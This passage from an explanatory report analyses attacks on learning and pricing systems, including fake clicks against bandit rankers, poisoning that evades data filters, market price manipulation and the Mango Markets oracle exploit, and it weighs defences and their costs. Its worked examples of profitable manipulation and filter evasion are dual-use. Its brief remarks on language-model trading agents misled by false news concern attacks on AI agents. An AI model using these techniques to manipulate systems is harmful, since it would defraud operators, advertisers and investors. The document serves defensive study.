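A click farm is a business that uses paid workers or automated devices to supply false visits. Wang and colleagues present click farms as a practical example of changing clicks, but their attacker deletes genuine users' clicks, which a click farm can't do. Jun and colleagues considered a more suitable attacker, one with access to the system that matches rewards to choices or sends them to the learning program. This attacker would have to be an insider or a hacker. Replacing items in visitors' browsers requires malware on many of their computers.

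False visits can still imitate a deletion, because a showing without a click lowers an item's rate. In the earlier two-result example, adding 15 unclicked showings of A at once would lower its rate from 50% to 20% (5 in 25). The ranker would then ignore A until about visit 97,000. This is longer than after the first four deletions, because the extra showings also shrink A's bonus.

But a false visitor sees only what the ranker shows. If three false visitors in a row ignore A, its rate falls to 38% and the ranker switches to B. The ranker shows A again about seven visits later, and A is likely to recover if the next few visitors are genuine. To keep A down for longer, the attacker would have to supply most of the visits at which A appears.

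Pushing the target up is easier for a click farm, but the number of false clicks needed rises with the number of genuine showings, as in the earlier calculation for raw click-through rates. The 2,000-round attempt to add clicks failed, which is consistent with this.

The change may weaken the attack-then-quit method least. A false visitor who sees a list and clicks only on the target produces the data the method requires, except that genuine visitors' clicks remain. Suppose genuine visitors click the target 20% of the time and the best rival 50% of the time, and look at both equally often. If a share v of all visits is false, the target's click rate is v + 0.2(1 − v) and the rival's is 0.5(1 − v). The target leads once v exceeds about 23%. With half the visits false, it leads by 60% to 25%.

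The click farm would have to keep this up only until BatchRank made its split, although a smaller lead would take longer to detect. Wang and colleagues didn't test this version. An operator who restarted the ranker from time to time would force the attacker to start over.

### Adding feedback without changing any

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, tested an attacker who can add false ratings but can't change genuine feedback. The false ratings must lie within the normal range, and the algorithm treats them as real. They tried to make the UCB algorithm recommend the least popular of ten MovieLens films most often. Ratings were zero or one, and the runs lasted up to a million rounds, counting both genuine and false ratings.

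The attacker waits until the algorithm has enough ratings of a rival, then adds enough zeros to bring the rival's average below a cautious estimate of the target's. Under the experiment's settings, once a rival with N ratings falls below that level, the algorithm is very likely to ignore it until at least round e^(0.04N). That is round 55 for 100 ratings, about 3,000 for 200, and just over a million for 346, the number the attacker waits for. If those 346 ratings average 0.8 and the attacker needs to lower the average to 0.2, the attack takes 1,038 zeros.

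In the million-round runs, the algorithm chose the target 99.68% of the time. The 346 ratings that each of the nine rivals received before the attack account for nearly all the rest. Adding the false zero ratings in batches of at most ten, with pauses between batches, worked equally well. When Zeng and colleagues added the same number of false ratings at random times, the algorithm chose the target only 0.02% of the time, probably because genuine ratings had accumulated by then and diluted the false ones.

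These results show that the small amount of manipulation required in Jun and colleagues' theorem doesn't depend on changing genuine feedback. But Zeng and colleagues' theorems require the lowest possible rating to be far below the target's average. With ten films and the experiment's settings, that average would have to be at least 5.7, which is impossible because the scale only goes up to one. Zeng and colleagues note that a weaker condition is enough in practice: the target must have enough ratings by the time of the attack for its average to be clearly above zero. The film experiment met this condition.

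A more serious problem is that the model lets the attacker rate any film at any time, while honest users rate only the film that the algorithm recommends. On a restaurant review site, anyone can review any restaurant, so honest reviews would keep arriving for a restaurant that the site had stopped recommending. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that if such reviews arrive at a steady rate, the amount of false feedback the attacker needs may grow in proportion to the number of rounds. On a search results page, neither honest visitors nor the attacker can click on a result that isn't there. The attack needs little false feedback only where the attacker can rate hidden items and honest users mostly can't, for example if the operator accepts ratings sent directly to its server without checking what it showed the user.

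Zeng and colleagues' algorithm also accepts every rating and ignores who sent it. Many recommendation systems compare users with similar tastes, so a fake account might influence some people's recommendations much more than others'. The experiment doesn't cover such systems or bandit algorithms that adapt their choices to each user.

Golrezaei, Manshadi and Schneider (2020), in *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users*, studied a model closer to the position of a real click farm, in which an online shop ranks its products using data from real and fake customers it can't tell apart. They showed that learning algorithms that are optimal without fake customers may settle on very poor rankings when sellers simply add fake ones. Other bandit algorithms, built to resist corrupted feedback, can limit the damage.

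## What manipulation costs and what it earns

Some attacks on bandit algorithms need very few false clicks, but someone who attacks for profit also has to ask what each click costs and what the result is worth. The attack pays if

influence × value of influence > points × cost per point + expected penalty

Influence is how far the injected data move a price, an estimate or a rank, and its value is what each unit of movement is worth to the attacker. Suppose a trader with 1,000 shares to sell can gain 2,000 by raising a quote by 2. If this takes 20 small trades with a fee of 10 each, the fees total 200, leaving 1,800 for the trader to weigh against the risk of punishment.

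The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. One of the Timber Hill traders made NOK 243,000. If the authorities confiscated all of that and added a fine of NOK 500,000, the scheme would be profitable on average only when the chance of getting caught was below 33%.

### When buying and selling back makes a profit

A trader who buys shares and then sells them usually loses money, even if nothing else moves the price, because buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down. *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (Huberman and Stanzl, 2004) shows when a trader can avoid this loss.

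Their trader has no opinion about what the share is worth but knows exactly how trades move its price. A trade of q shares (negative for a sale) has two effects:

price paid = quote + P(q)

next quote = quote + U(q) + effect of news

P is the immediate price impact. U is the lasting part, which later trades also face, so it is the market's update rule. A round trip is a series of trades whose purchases and sales add up to zero. Huberman and Stanzl call a round trip a price manipulation if its expected profit is positive.

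They proved that if P and U stay the same over time, and the trader can make enough trades and choose their sizes freely, U has to be proportional to trade size, or some round trip will make money on average. P can have a more complicated shape. If U is proportional to trade size, manipulation is impossible as long as P is the same for purchases and sales and is at least half as large as U.

Manipulation can be profitable when a trade's effect on the price is not proportional to its size. Suppose a trade of q shares permanently moves the price by 0.1 × √q, and the trader pays the new price. The price starts at 100, and the trader buys 100 shares one at a time. Each purchase raises the price by 0.1, so the price reaches 110 and the shares cost 10,505. The trader then sells all 100 in one trade, which lowers the price by only 1, and receives 10,900, for a profit of 395. If each share moved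 the price by 0.1 whatever the size of the trade, the single sale would return the price to 100 and the trader would lose 505.

Timber Hill's robot broke the rule more severely, because its quotes moved by the same amount after a trade of any size. If large trades instead moved the price more than in proportion to their size, the trader would do the reverse, buying in large lots and selling in small ones.

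A difference between purchases and sales also creates an opportunity. Suppose buying 100 shares raises the price by 0.10 but selling 100 lowers it by only 0.06. A trader who makes m purchases of 100 shares and then m sales of 100 earns

2m² − 8m

This is a loss for up to three purchases, zero for four, and a profit of 120 for ten and 640 for twenty. The profit eventually grows with the square of the number of trades, while fees normally grow in proportion to that number. A fee of 5 per trade would raise the break-even point from four purchases to nine, but a trader with enough money could still buy more than that and profit. Huberman and Stanzl call the extreme case a quasi-arbitrage, in which the expected profit and the ratio of that profit to its risk grow without limit.

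Timing can have the same effect as size. In one of their examples, a share starts at 10, and each share bought in the first two periods raises the price by 1. Trades in the third period don't affect the price. A trader who buys two shares at 12 and two at 14 spends 52, then sells all four at 14 for 56. Buying four shares in each of the first two periods instead of two raises the profit from 4 to 16. So a manipulator would like to buy when the market is quiet and sell when it is busy, and would lose money doing the reverse.

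### Do real markets allow it?

Researchers who measure price impact often find that it isn't proportional to trade size, and some find that large purchases move prices more than large sales do. Huberman and Stanzl point out that, taken literally, such estimates imply that price manipulation is possible. They suggest that researchers may instead have overlooked changes in impact over time, or failed to separate its temporary and permanent parts.

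Later theory supports that caution. Studies commonly find that when a trader splits a large order into many pieces, the order's total impact on the price grows with the square root of its size. In *A Fully Consistent, Minimal Model for Non-linear Market Impact*, Donier, Bonart and colleagues (2014) built a model of the order book that reproduces this square-root law and proved that the model doesn't allow price manipulation. The example above applied a fixed square-root rule to each trade, but in this model the price follows a more complicated path if the trader stops or reverses direction. Curved price impact is therefore weak evidence that manipulation is profitable.

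A purchase by someone who knows nothing can also raise a price for economic reasons. *Stock-Price Manipulation* (Allen and Gale, 1992) studies a speculator who only buys and sells shares, without trading on inside information or spreading false information. It shows that this speculator can profit even when everyone else is rational, provided that investors think the buyer might be informed.

As an invented example, suppose three-quarters of large buyers know good news that makes a share worth 120, while the rest buy when there is no such news and the share is worth 100. After a large purchase, investors value the share at 115. An uninformed buyer who paid 110 on average can sell at 115 before the truth comes out. But if this attracts imitators until only a quarter of large buyers are informed, the price rises only to 105, and the scheme loses money. In Allen and Gale's model, limits on how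 much each person can trade keep the manipulation from destroying the market in this way.

A market maker that learned from its losses, unlike Timber Hill's robot, might make the same correction and respond less to large purchases.

Allen and Gorton (1991), in *Stock Price Manipulation, Market Microstructure and Asymmetric Information*, give a reason why purchases would move prices more than sales. Buyers can usually choose when to trade, so uninformed buyers tend to trade at the same times to avoid dealing with informed traders. A purchase at any other time is more likely than a sale to come from an informed trader, so the price reacts more strongly to it. This produces the asymmetry in the second numerical example, and they conclude that uninformed manipulation may be profitable.

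### Losing on the trade and winning elsewhere

An attacker can still profit from manipulating a price rule that meets Huberman and Stanzl's condition if the gain comes from outside the round trip. *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (2021), a paper from the consultancy Brattle, describes traders who accept losses on trades that move a published price index because they hold a larger position whose value depends on the index.

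Suppose each share traded moves the price permanently by λ, and a trader buys Q shares in one trade and later sells them in another. The trader pays λQ above the starting price and sells at the starting price, so the loss is λQ². If the trader also holds a contract that pays according to the price of S shares, and the contract settles before the sale, it gains λQS. The total profit is

λQ(S − Q)

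which is positive whenever the contract covers more shares than the trader has to buy. With λ = 0.001, buying 1,000 shares moves the price by 1 and loses 1,000. A contract on 10,000 shares gains 10,000.

Programs that react to prices can create a similar opportunity. Huberman and Stanzl assumed that other people's orders don't depend on what the trader does. *Optimal attacks* finds that if investors' rules force them to trade when a recorded price changes, round trips can be profitable even in a market that meets Huberman and Stanzl's condition.

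For example, suppose λ is still 0.001 and a fund must sell 5,000 shares if the price falls below 95. The price is 96. A trader borrows 2,000 shares and sells them at 94, which triggers the fund's sale, and that sale takes the price to 89. The trader buys the shares back at 91, returns them to the lender and makes 6,000. Without the fund's sale, the trader would have bought the shares back at 96 and lost 4,000.

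### Mango Markets, October 2022

The largest documented gain among the cases here came from Mango Markets, a digital-asset exchange run by programs on a blockchain (a shared record of transactions). On 11 October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg borrowed over $110 million from the exchange after raising the price of MNGO, its token, whose holders could vote on the exchange's rules.

Mango Markets let customers borrow against the value of their holdings. It valued those holdings with an oracle, a program that brings outside prices onto a blockchain. The oracle averaged the prices on three other exchanges. It applied a fixed rule to new data and didn't learn from it, so the scheme was neither poisoning nor, in the usual sense, evasion.

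The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2023) alleges that Eisenberg opened two anonymous accounts and put $5 million into each. According to the complaint, one account bet that the MNGO token would rise, using over 400 million contracts whose value followed the token's price, and the other took the opposite side of the same contracts. The complaint puts the value of each position at about $19 million.

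Eisenberg then bought large amounts of MNGO on all three of the exchanges that supplied the oracle. In less than half an hour, the price on Mango Markets rose from about $0.04 to $0.54, and the value of his contracts for a price rise grew from $19 million to over $200 million. The other account could lose no more than the $5 million in it. He used the inflated contracts as collateral to borrow $114 million, almost everything Mango Markets had available, and moved the money elsewhere. MNGO soon fell to about $0.02.

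These figures are roughly consistent. At $0.54, 400 million contracts are worth $216 million. At $0.04 they are worth $16 million, so the number of contracts was probably closer to 475 million. The price reached $0.13, $0.45 and $0.91 on the three exchanges, which averages about $0.50 rather than $0.54, but prices were changing quickly and the CFTC gives them only approximately. The SEC's *Avraham Eisenberg*, about the US securities regulator's separate lawsuit, puts the borrowing at about $116 million.

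The purchases were small in comparison. On one of the three exchanges, Eisenberg paid just over $75,000 for a little over a million MNGO, about a third of a normal day's trading there, and raised the price more than tenfold. At $0.02 each, those tokens were worth about $20,000, so he lost around $55,000 on them, as Huberman and Stanzl's theory would predict. But for every token he bought on that exchange, he held roughly 400 contracts that gained from the higher price.

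The next day Eisenberg offered to return about $51 million if Mango Markets treated the remaining $65 million as a "bug bounty", a reward for reporting a flaw, and didn't pursue a criminal investigation. He eventually returned $67 million, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* (2025). That left him with $47 million to $49 million, close to the $50 million he seemed at one point to be keeping, according to American Banker's *CFTC sues trader over alleged $114 million Mango Markets crypto swaps scam*. If he also lost both his $5 million deposits, his gain was at most $37 million to $39 million before subtracting the losses on the tokens.

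### The conviction and its reversal

In April 2024 a jury in New York convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions.

The judge found that Eisenberg had manipulated the price of MNGO to obtain the loans, according to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025). But he vacated the two commodities convictions because the prosecutors hadn't shown that the crimes took place in New York. Eisenberg had been elsewhere, and nobody had alleged that Mango Markets or the other exchanges were in New York.

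The wire fraud charge depended on whether Eisenberg had told the exchange anything false, a question that matters more for automated systems. The judge acquitted him because there was too little evidence that he had. Law360's *3 Rulings Show Hurdles to Proving Market Manipulation Fraud* (2025) explains that the exchange had no rules against manipulation, no formal requirement to repay a loan and no requirement to maintain enough collateral. The prosecutors argued that by borrowing, Eisenberg had implied that his collateral was really worth something. The judge answered that the platform had measured the collateral's value automatically.

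The government appealed. In a filing of 22 December 2025, quoted in DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, prosecutors argued that the word "borrow" itself conveys an intention to repay. They added that the exchange's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and stay above a minimum "Health Ratio" until they repaid. They also compared the exchange's code to the programs banks use to approve loans, and pointed out that people could change or pause the code, as they did after Eisenberg's trades.

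The acquittal may not be final, because the appeal was still pending when DL News reported on it. By then, Eisenberg was serving a four-year sentence for an unrelated crime. Both this case and the Timber Hill case ended, at least for a time, without a conviction, even though a court had found that the trader manipulated a price. But the reasons differ too much to suggest that exploiting a program is generally lawful. Better terms of service might have changed the ruling on wire fraud, and a trial elsewhere might have avoided the problem with the other two charges.

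### What a false click is worth

In search, the attacker gains the extra visits that a higher position brings. One rough way to value a visit is by what it would cost to buy through advertising. *Click Fraud Resistant Methods for Learning Click-Through Rates* (Immorlica, Jain and colleagues, 2005) puts the price of an advertising click at "on the order of $1". That is what an advertiser paid the search engine about 20 years ago, not what a seller of false clicks charges.

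Let a search engine remember M months of clicks, and let a page need k false clicks for every genuine search in memory to overtake its rival. Each false click costs c. The higher position then brings g extra visits per search, each worth v, for T months. If the number of searches per month is steady, the attack pays when

v × g × T/M > k × c

A rare query requires fewer false clicks but brings proportionally fewer visits, so a query's popularity does not affect the number of false clicks needed per visit gained. Rare queries are still attractive to an attacker because 15 false clicks are much easier to obtain and hide than 142,858.

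In the earlier calculation for an engine that ranks by raw click-through rates, a page with a rate of 20% needed about 0.143 false clicks per genuine showing to pass a rival with 30%. Suppose the higher position raises the page's own rate to 30%, so g is 0.1, and each visit is worth $1. If the gain lasts as long as the engine's memory, the attacker can pay up to 70 cents per false click. If it lasts only one month and the memory is 13 months, the limit is about 5 cents.

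A worker who stays on the page for two minutes, to look like a real visitor, can make at most 30 visits an hour. At an assumed wage of $3 an hour, each click costs at least 10 cents, and the higher position has to last nearly two months to pay for itself. In Fishkin's second test on Google, the clicks raised the page's position, but it soon fell back. On these assumptions, a gain that brief would lose money.

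The attack is less attractive once we account for two factors the formula leaves out, which are the risk that the engine penalises the page and the other ranking signals, which would raise the number of clicks needed. It could still be worthwhile for a seller of expensive goods, because one extra customer may be worth far more than a typical click.

### Click fraud and a learning rule that cancels it

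A false click on an advertisement does direct damage because the advertiser has to pay for it. In click fraud, somebody clicks on an ad only to increase the advertiser's bill. The culprit might be a rival trying to use up the advertiser's budget, or somebody who earns money from the clicks. At $1 each, a million false clicks from a simple script cost the advertiser $1 million. Google's finance chief, George Reyes, said of click fraud that "potentially, it threatens our business model".

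Charging advertisers each time an ad is shown, instead of each time it is clicked, would make the fraud harder. If 1% of showings lead to a click and a click costs $1, a showing is worth one cent, so running up a $1 million bill would take 100 million false showings instead of 1 million false clicks. But advertisers were used to paying by the click and can more easily judge what a click is worth to them. Immorlica and colleagues looked for a way to keep selling clicks while removing the incentive for fraud.

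In the auction they studied, the search engine multiplies each advertiser's bid by the estimated click-through rate of its ad, and the highest product wins. When somebody clicks, the winner pays

price per click = (runner-up's bid × runner-up's estimated rate) / winner's estimated rate

Suppose the runner-up bids $1 and has an estimated rate of 5%, so the formula's numerator is 5 cents. If the winner's estimated rate is 10%, the winner pays 50 cents per click. A false click costs the winner 50 cents immediately, but it also raises the winner's estimated rate, which makes later clicks cheaper. Whether the savings equal the cost depends on how the engine updates its estimate.

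One simple rule sets the rate to one divided by the number of showings between the last two clicks, so a gap of ten showings gives a rate of 10%. The next click then always costs 5 cents times the previous gap. In one example, genuine clicks arrive at every tenth showing, and an attacker inserts one extra showing, with a click, after four genuine showings.

| Click | Showings since the previous click | Price without the false click | Price with it |
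|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 10 | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| False | 5 | – | 50 cents |
| Genuine | 6 | 50 cents | 25 cents |
| Genuine | 10 | 50 cents | 30 cents |
| Genuine | 10 | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| Total | | $2.00 | $2.05 |

The advertiser pays 50 cents for the false click and saves 45 cents on the next two genuine ones. The remaining 5 cents is the price of the extra showing. Under this rule, the advertiser pays for each gap between clicks exactly once, so an attacker who adds clicks only divides the same showings into smaller gaps.

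Immorlica and colleagues proved a general version for "click-based" rules, which may give older showings less weight, but only according to how many clicks have come since, not how much time has passed or how many showings there have been. The weights must fade quickly enough that the sum of i × δ(i) is finite, where δ(i) is the weight of the i-th most recent gap between clicks. The rule also can't add a small constant to the estimate, as some engines might do to keep it above zero. Under these conditions, an attacker can raise the average expected payment per showing by at most an amount that shrinks to zero as the number of showings grows.

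The theorem allows for a very powerful attacker, who may know every genuine click in advance and supply a large fraction of all showings. Its assumptions about the market are more restrictive. There is only one ad slot, the same advertiser keeps winning it, and the runner-up's bid and estimated click rate stay constant. The true click rate can change but can't get arbitrarily close to zero.

More familiar learning rules fail this test. Suppose the engine estimates the click rate from a fixed number of recent showings. An attacker can click on every false showing for one such window, then stop clicking for the next. At first the estimate is low, so the advertiser pays a high price for each click in the burst. By the time the estimate has risen and clicks are cheap, the attacker has stopped. By the paper's formula, if a tenth of showings are false, this raises the average payment per showing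 by about 5% when the genuine click rate is 10%, and by about 47% when it is 1%.

Click-based learning protects the advertiser's bill but doesn't keep the estimated click rate accurate. The false click in the table briefly raises the estimate from 10% to 20%. The theorem excludes cases with a close competitor, where false clicks could change who wins the auction. The method also has no direct equivalent for ordinary search results, because websites pay nothing for clicks there and no immediate cost offsets the benefit of a higher rank.

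### Who has a reason to fix the flaw?

An operator gains from fixing a flaw if its avoided losses exceed the cost of the fix, including the value of any useful features it has to give up. If a flaw causes $1 million of damage a year and a fix costs $200,000, the fix is worthwhile overall, but the operator saves money only if it bears more than a fifth of the damage. The table shows how much the distribution of damage can vary.

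| Case | What a point costs | Points needed | Where the profit comes from | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timber Hill | A fee and the risk on a few shares | A few small trades each time | Selling a larger holding at the raised quote | Timber Hill |
| Spoofing | Nothing unless somebody fills the order | One large order or several | A better price on a real trade | Mostly traders who read the order book |
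| Mango Markets | Tokens bought at rising prices | Just over 1 million tokens on one exchange, plus purchases on two others | A loan against overvalued collateral | The exchange's reserves and depositors |
| False news | Little, if the attacker can reach the feed | Often one item | Trading against the misled agents | The agents' owners, but not consistently |
| False clicks in search | A worker's time, or software and internet addresses | Roughly proportional to the genuine clicks in memory | Extra visits | Displaced websites and people searching |
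| Click fraud | The same | About a million for a $1 million bill | A rival's spent budget or income from clicks | The advertiser |

Timber Hill had the clearest incentive to act, because its robot was losing money. Even so, the scheme ran for about four months, perhaps because the losses were small for a large firm. The Norwegian bank whose derivatives the false prices affected could complain to the exchange but couldn't change the robot.

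The people who could vote on Mango Markets' rules eventually paid for much of the damage, at least indirectly. They approved a transfer of $42 million to reimburse users, according to Blockworks' *Avi Eisenberg Faces More Charges*. With the $67 million Eisenberg returned, this covered about $109 million of the $114–116 million he borrowed. MNGO also lost about half its value, which gave its holders a strong reason to improve the oracle, but only after most of the available money was gone. Before the attack, a safer rule would have required them to accept drawbacks such as lower lending limits, with no visible benefit.

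An advertising platform may even earn money from the attack. Suppose it sells a million clicks at $1 each, of which 100,000 are false. If advertisers don't notice, the platform earns an extra $100,000 that it would lose by removing the false clicks. If advertisers know that a tenth of clicks are false, they will pay only 90 cents per click, and the platform earns $900,000, the same as it would from the genuine clicks alone at $1 each. It then gains nothing from the fraud, and it loses money if any advertiser leaves because of it. Advertisers who can measure how many clicks lead to sales therefore give the platform a reason to remove false clicks. Reyes's remark suggests that Google was worried about this.

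The incentive to prevent manipulation is probably weaker for language-model trading agents. If false news leads to a bad trade, the account's owner bears the loss, while the broker can still earn money from the trade and the model's supplier still gets paid for the query. The owner may also be unable to tell a manipulated decision from an ordinary bad one, particularly since false news sometimes left the agent better off.

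## Which defences work, and what they cost

Manipulation is hard to filter out because injected data can look exactly like a genuine change. If fifty people suddenly start clicking on a page, the page may have become more useful, or they may be working for its owner. A program that resists sudden changes will usually respond more slowly to genuine ones.

Suppose a program estimates a price from its last 100 readings, of which 90 are honest readings of 50 and 10 are false ones of 1,000. The mean is 145, but the median is still 50.

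Now suppose all the readings are honest and the true price jumps from 50 to 60. The mean starts to move immediately, reaching 55 after 50 new readings and 60 after 100. The median stays at 50 for the first 49 new readings and reaches 60 at the 51st. Over all 100 readings, the two estimates have the same total error, but more of the median's error comes soon after the jump, when traders who know the new price are most likely to take advantage of it.

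If the median covered only the last 20 readings, it would follow the jump after 11 new readings, but 11 false readings of 60 would move it just as far.

### Medians and trimming

A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest readings and averages the rest. The table compares the three estimates for 100 readings, where the trimmed mean discards the top ten and bottom ten.

| Readings | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
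|---|---|---|---|
| 90 honest at 50, 10 false at 1,000 | 145 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 honest at 50, 20 false at 1,000 | 240 | 169 | 50 |
| 49 honest at 50, 51 false at 1,000 | 535 | 537 | 1,000 |
| 70 honest spread evenly from 40 to 60, 30 false at 60 | 53.0 | 53.6 | 54.3 |

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) defines a method's breakdown point as the amount of contaminated data that lets an attacker manipulate its result arbitrarily. Here the breakdown point is a single reading for the mean, just over a tenth of the readings for the trimmed mean and about half for the median. Trimming and medians therefore stop an outlier attack, but not a coordinated attack that controls most of the readings.

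A coordinated minority can also do some damage, as the last row shows. All 30 false readings are within the honest range, so trimming has no extreme values to remove. The median moves furthest because it depends only on how many readings lie on each side.

Nehemya and colleagues say some trading systems already ignore abnormal changes in their data, because errors are common in fast market feeds. They designed the tiny price changes in their attack to pass such filters.

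Attackers can also evade more elaborate filters. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tests five filters that remove unusual points before a model trains. One removes points far from their nearest neighbours, so the attacker puts several false points close together to make each one look normal. Another removes points far from the average of their class, so the attacker calculates positions just inside the limit.

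Attacks designed to evade data filters raised a spam detector's error rate from 3% to 24% by adding 3% false data to its training set. Older attacks that didn't account for such filters failed. The new attacks relied on knowing the clean training data and the defender's method. Attackers who know less may still get caught, so filters are worth having against careless attackers.

### Limits on each account

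An operator can also limit how much any one account influences the result. In an earlier example, a page needed 143 false clicks to overtake its rival. If the search engine counts only one click per account for each query, the attacker needs 143 accounts. These would cost $143 at an assumed price of $1 each, but reusing them to promote 100 pages would reduce the cost to $1.43 per page.

Such a limit would probably have weakened Google's test of Bing, in which 20 engineers did all the clicking. If Bing had required clicks from 29 different people, the engineers would have failed however often they clicked.

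The limit stops one person from cheaply repeating the same action, but not a crowd of paid workers or software that sends searches from thousands of strangers' browsers. An attacker who knows about the limit will spread the activity over more accounts (using many false identities is called a Sybil attack). Some attackers can afford this. Golrezaei and colleagues cite a news report that certain Amazon sellers paid $10,000 a month for top positions.

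The operator could give new accounts little weight until they have built up a history. This makes useful false accounts harder to get, but the algorithm also learns less from honest newcomers, and attackers may buy old accounts. Per-account limits also conflict with removing identifying information from click data, which Microsoft does.

In markets, a trading firm usually can't apply such a limit itself because the order book doesn't show who placed each order. The exchange or the broker would have to apply it.

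### Testing data before learning from it

Another defence accepts a new data point only if learning from it doesn't make the model worse. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed a version called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. It trains one copy of the model with the new point and one without, then tests both on examples with known correct labels. If the new point causes substantially more errors, the operator discards it.

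The defence was tested against two attacks on a spam filter. In a "dictionary" attack, the attacker sends spam full of ordinary words, so the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. In a "focused" attack, the spam contains words the attacker expects in one email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, so that the filter will block that email.

In an initial small test, RONI caught every dictionary attack email without rejecting any of 120 ordinary spam emails, but it couldn't distinguish focused attack emails from other spam. In a larger test by Barreno and colleagues, it again caught every dictionary attack email. It caught only 7% of focused attack emails when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target email's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. When the attacker knew all the words, only 21% of target emails were correctly classified as legitimate, even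 with the defence.

RONI can miss a focused attack because the attack harms one future email, which may not resemble anything in the test set. It would probably also miss false clicks on a rare query, unless the operator's trusted examples included that query. An attacker who knows about RONI can therefore choose a narrow target.

RONI also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking. It rejected about 3% of ordinary emails, and the share of legitimate email that the filter classified correctly fell from 97% to 95%, although the share of spam it caught rose from 80% to 87%. Training took about 100 times as long. Barreno and colleagues warn that the defence may also reject a new type of spam because it looks so unlike earlier spam. A price model that used yesterday's prices as its trusted examples would have the same problem after a genuine jump from 50 to 60.

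Watching the model's overall accuracy takes less work than testing every point. But the attack by Pang and colleagues kept accuracy nearly constant until one final update made it drop, and the altered data made up less than 5% of the data the model had learned from. An operator who noticed the drop would need a copy of the model saved before the hidden preparation began, not just before the final update.

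### Bandit algorithms that tolerate false feedback

Filters are meant to identify false data. Some bandit algorithms are instead designed to limit the damage when they learn from false feedback. Researchers measure this damage as regret, the reward an algorithm loses compared with always choosing the best option. If the best result gets clicks 50% of the time and a search engine shows one that gets 40% for 1,000 visits, its regret is 100 clicks.

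*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) defines the total corruption C as the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change an attacker makes to any option's reward in that round. A false or deleted click changes a reward by at most 1, so 1,000 visits with false feedback give a C of at most 1,000.

Their algorithm runs several learners in parallel. The fast ones handle most visits and the slow ones only a few. A learner that handles one visit in 1,000 receives, on average, only one of 1,000 false clicks. It takes much longer to reach a conclusion, but when it rules out an option, the faster learners must drop that option too. The operator doesn't need to know C in advance.

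If there are K options and Δ is the gap between the best option's average reward and another's, the extra regret is at most about

K × C × (sum of 1/Δ over the worse options)

leaving out constants and logarithms. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, reduced this to about K × C. With ten options, nine of them 0.1 worse than the best, and C = 1,000, the first limit is 900,000 and the second 10,000. The omitted factors make both figures unreliable as forecasts, but the improvement is real.

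Gupta and colleagues' algorithm, BARBAR, works in stages, each roughly four times longer than the last. Using only results from the previous stage, it shows poor performers less often but never drops them completely. If false clicks make the best result look poor, the ranker still shows it occasionally, so honest clicks can restore it. Rankers that never reconsider an early decision can't recover this way, so an attacker could defeat them in a short opening period.

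Lykouris and colleagues proved that an attacker can inflict regret that grows in proportion to C on any algorithm that performs as well as possible on honest data. Masoudian and Seldin's *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (2021) gives an extra term that grows roughly with the square root of C, which seems better but may not be comparable. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (2021) points out that some papers calculate regret from the rewards before corruption and others from the rewards after it. The two measures can differ by as much as 2C, so low regret on the second doesn't guarantee that a website will lose few genuine clicks.

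Golrezaei and colleagues adapted these ideas to product rankings. They proved that ordinary UCB-type rankers can fail with a number of fake users that grows only as log² T, where T is the number of visits. This is about 190 fake users for a million visits if we ignore constants. Their first algorithm requires the operator to know the number of fake users, F, and widens its margin of uncertainty in proportion to F. Suppose F is 1,000 and the margin for a product shown n times includes F/n. To trust a difference of 10 percentage points between two products, the shop must show each of them more than 20,000 times. It needs these extra showings even if no fake users arrive, and it loses the algorithm's guarantee if more than 1,000 do. A second algorithm doesn't need to know F and did better than the first in simulations.

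These algorithms protect best against a short burst of false feedback, but an attacker who knows this can keep sending it. If a tenth of all visits are false, C grows in proportion to traffic. With ten options, BARBAR's limit is then as large as the total number of visits, so it guarantees nothing.

The proofs also need a lot of data. With ten options, a million visits and a 1% chance of failure, BARBAR's published formula requires showing all the options equally often for about 123,000 visits before the first comparison. The guarantee is therefore weakest for rare queries, which are the easiest to manipulate. A query with 1,000 searches a year would take about 123 years to reach the first comparison. An operator could use a smaller constant in the formula, but the proof would then no longer apply.

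The proofs also count genuine changes as corruption. Golrezaei and colleagues explain that research on changing environments is about following a moving target, whereas research on corruption assumes a fixed target that an attacker temporarily displaces. If a result's click rate rises by 20 percentage points halfway through a million visits, that counts as a C of 100,000 measured against the original rate. BARBAR would probably detect the change in a later stage, but each stage is longer than the last, so this could take a long time.

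Recent theory has extended the guarantees without removing these drawbacks. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (March 2026) describes the standard benchmark as a limit that adds the loss from corruption to ordinary regret, as Gupta and colleagues' limit does. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) assumes that the operator knows C, and one of its algorithms uses longer learning periods to dilute the false feedback. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) gives a method that keeps an algorithm's averages statistically reliable as long as C grows more slowly than the square root of the number of rounds. For a million visits, that square root is 1,000, or 0.1% of the visits. These mathematical results don't show how many search engines or trading firms use such algorithms.

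### Checking a sample of feedback

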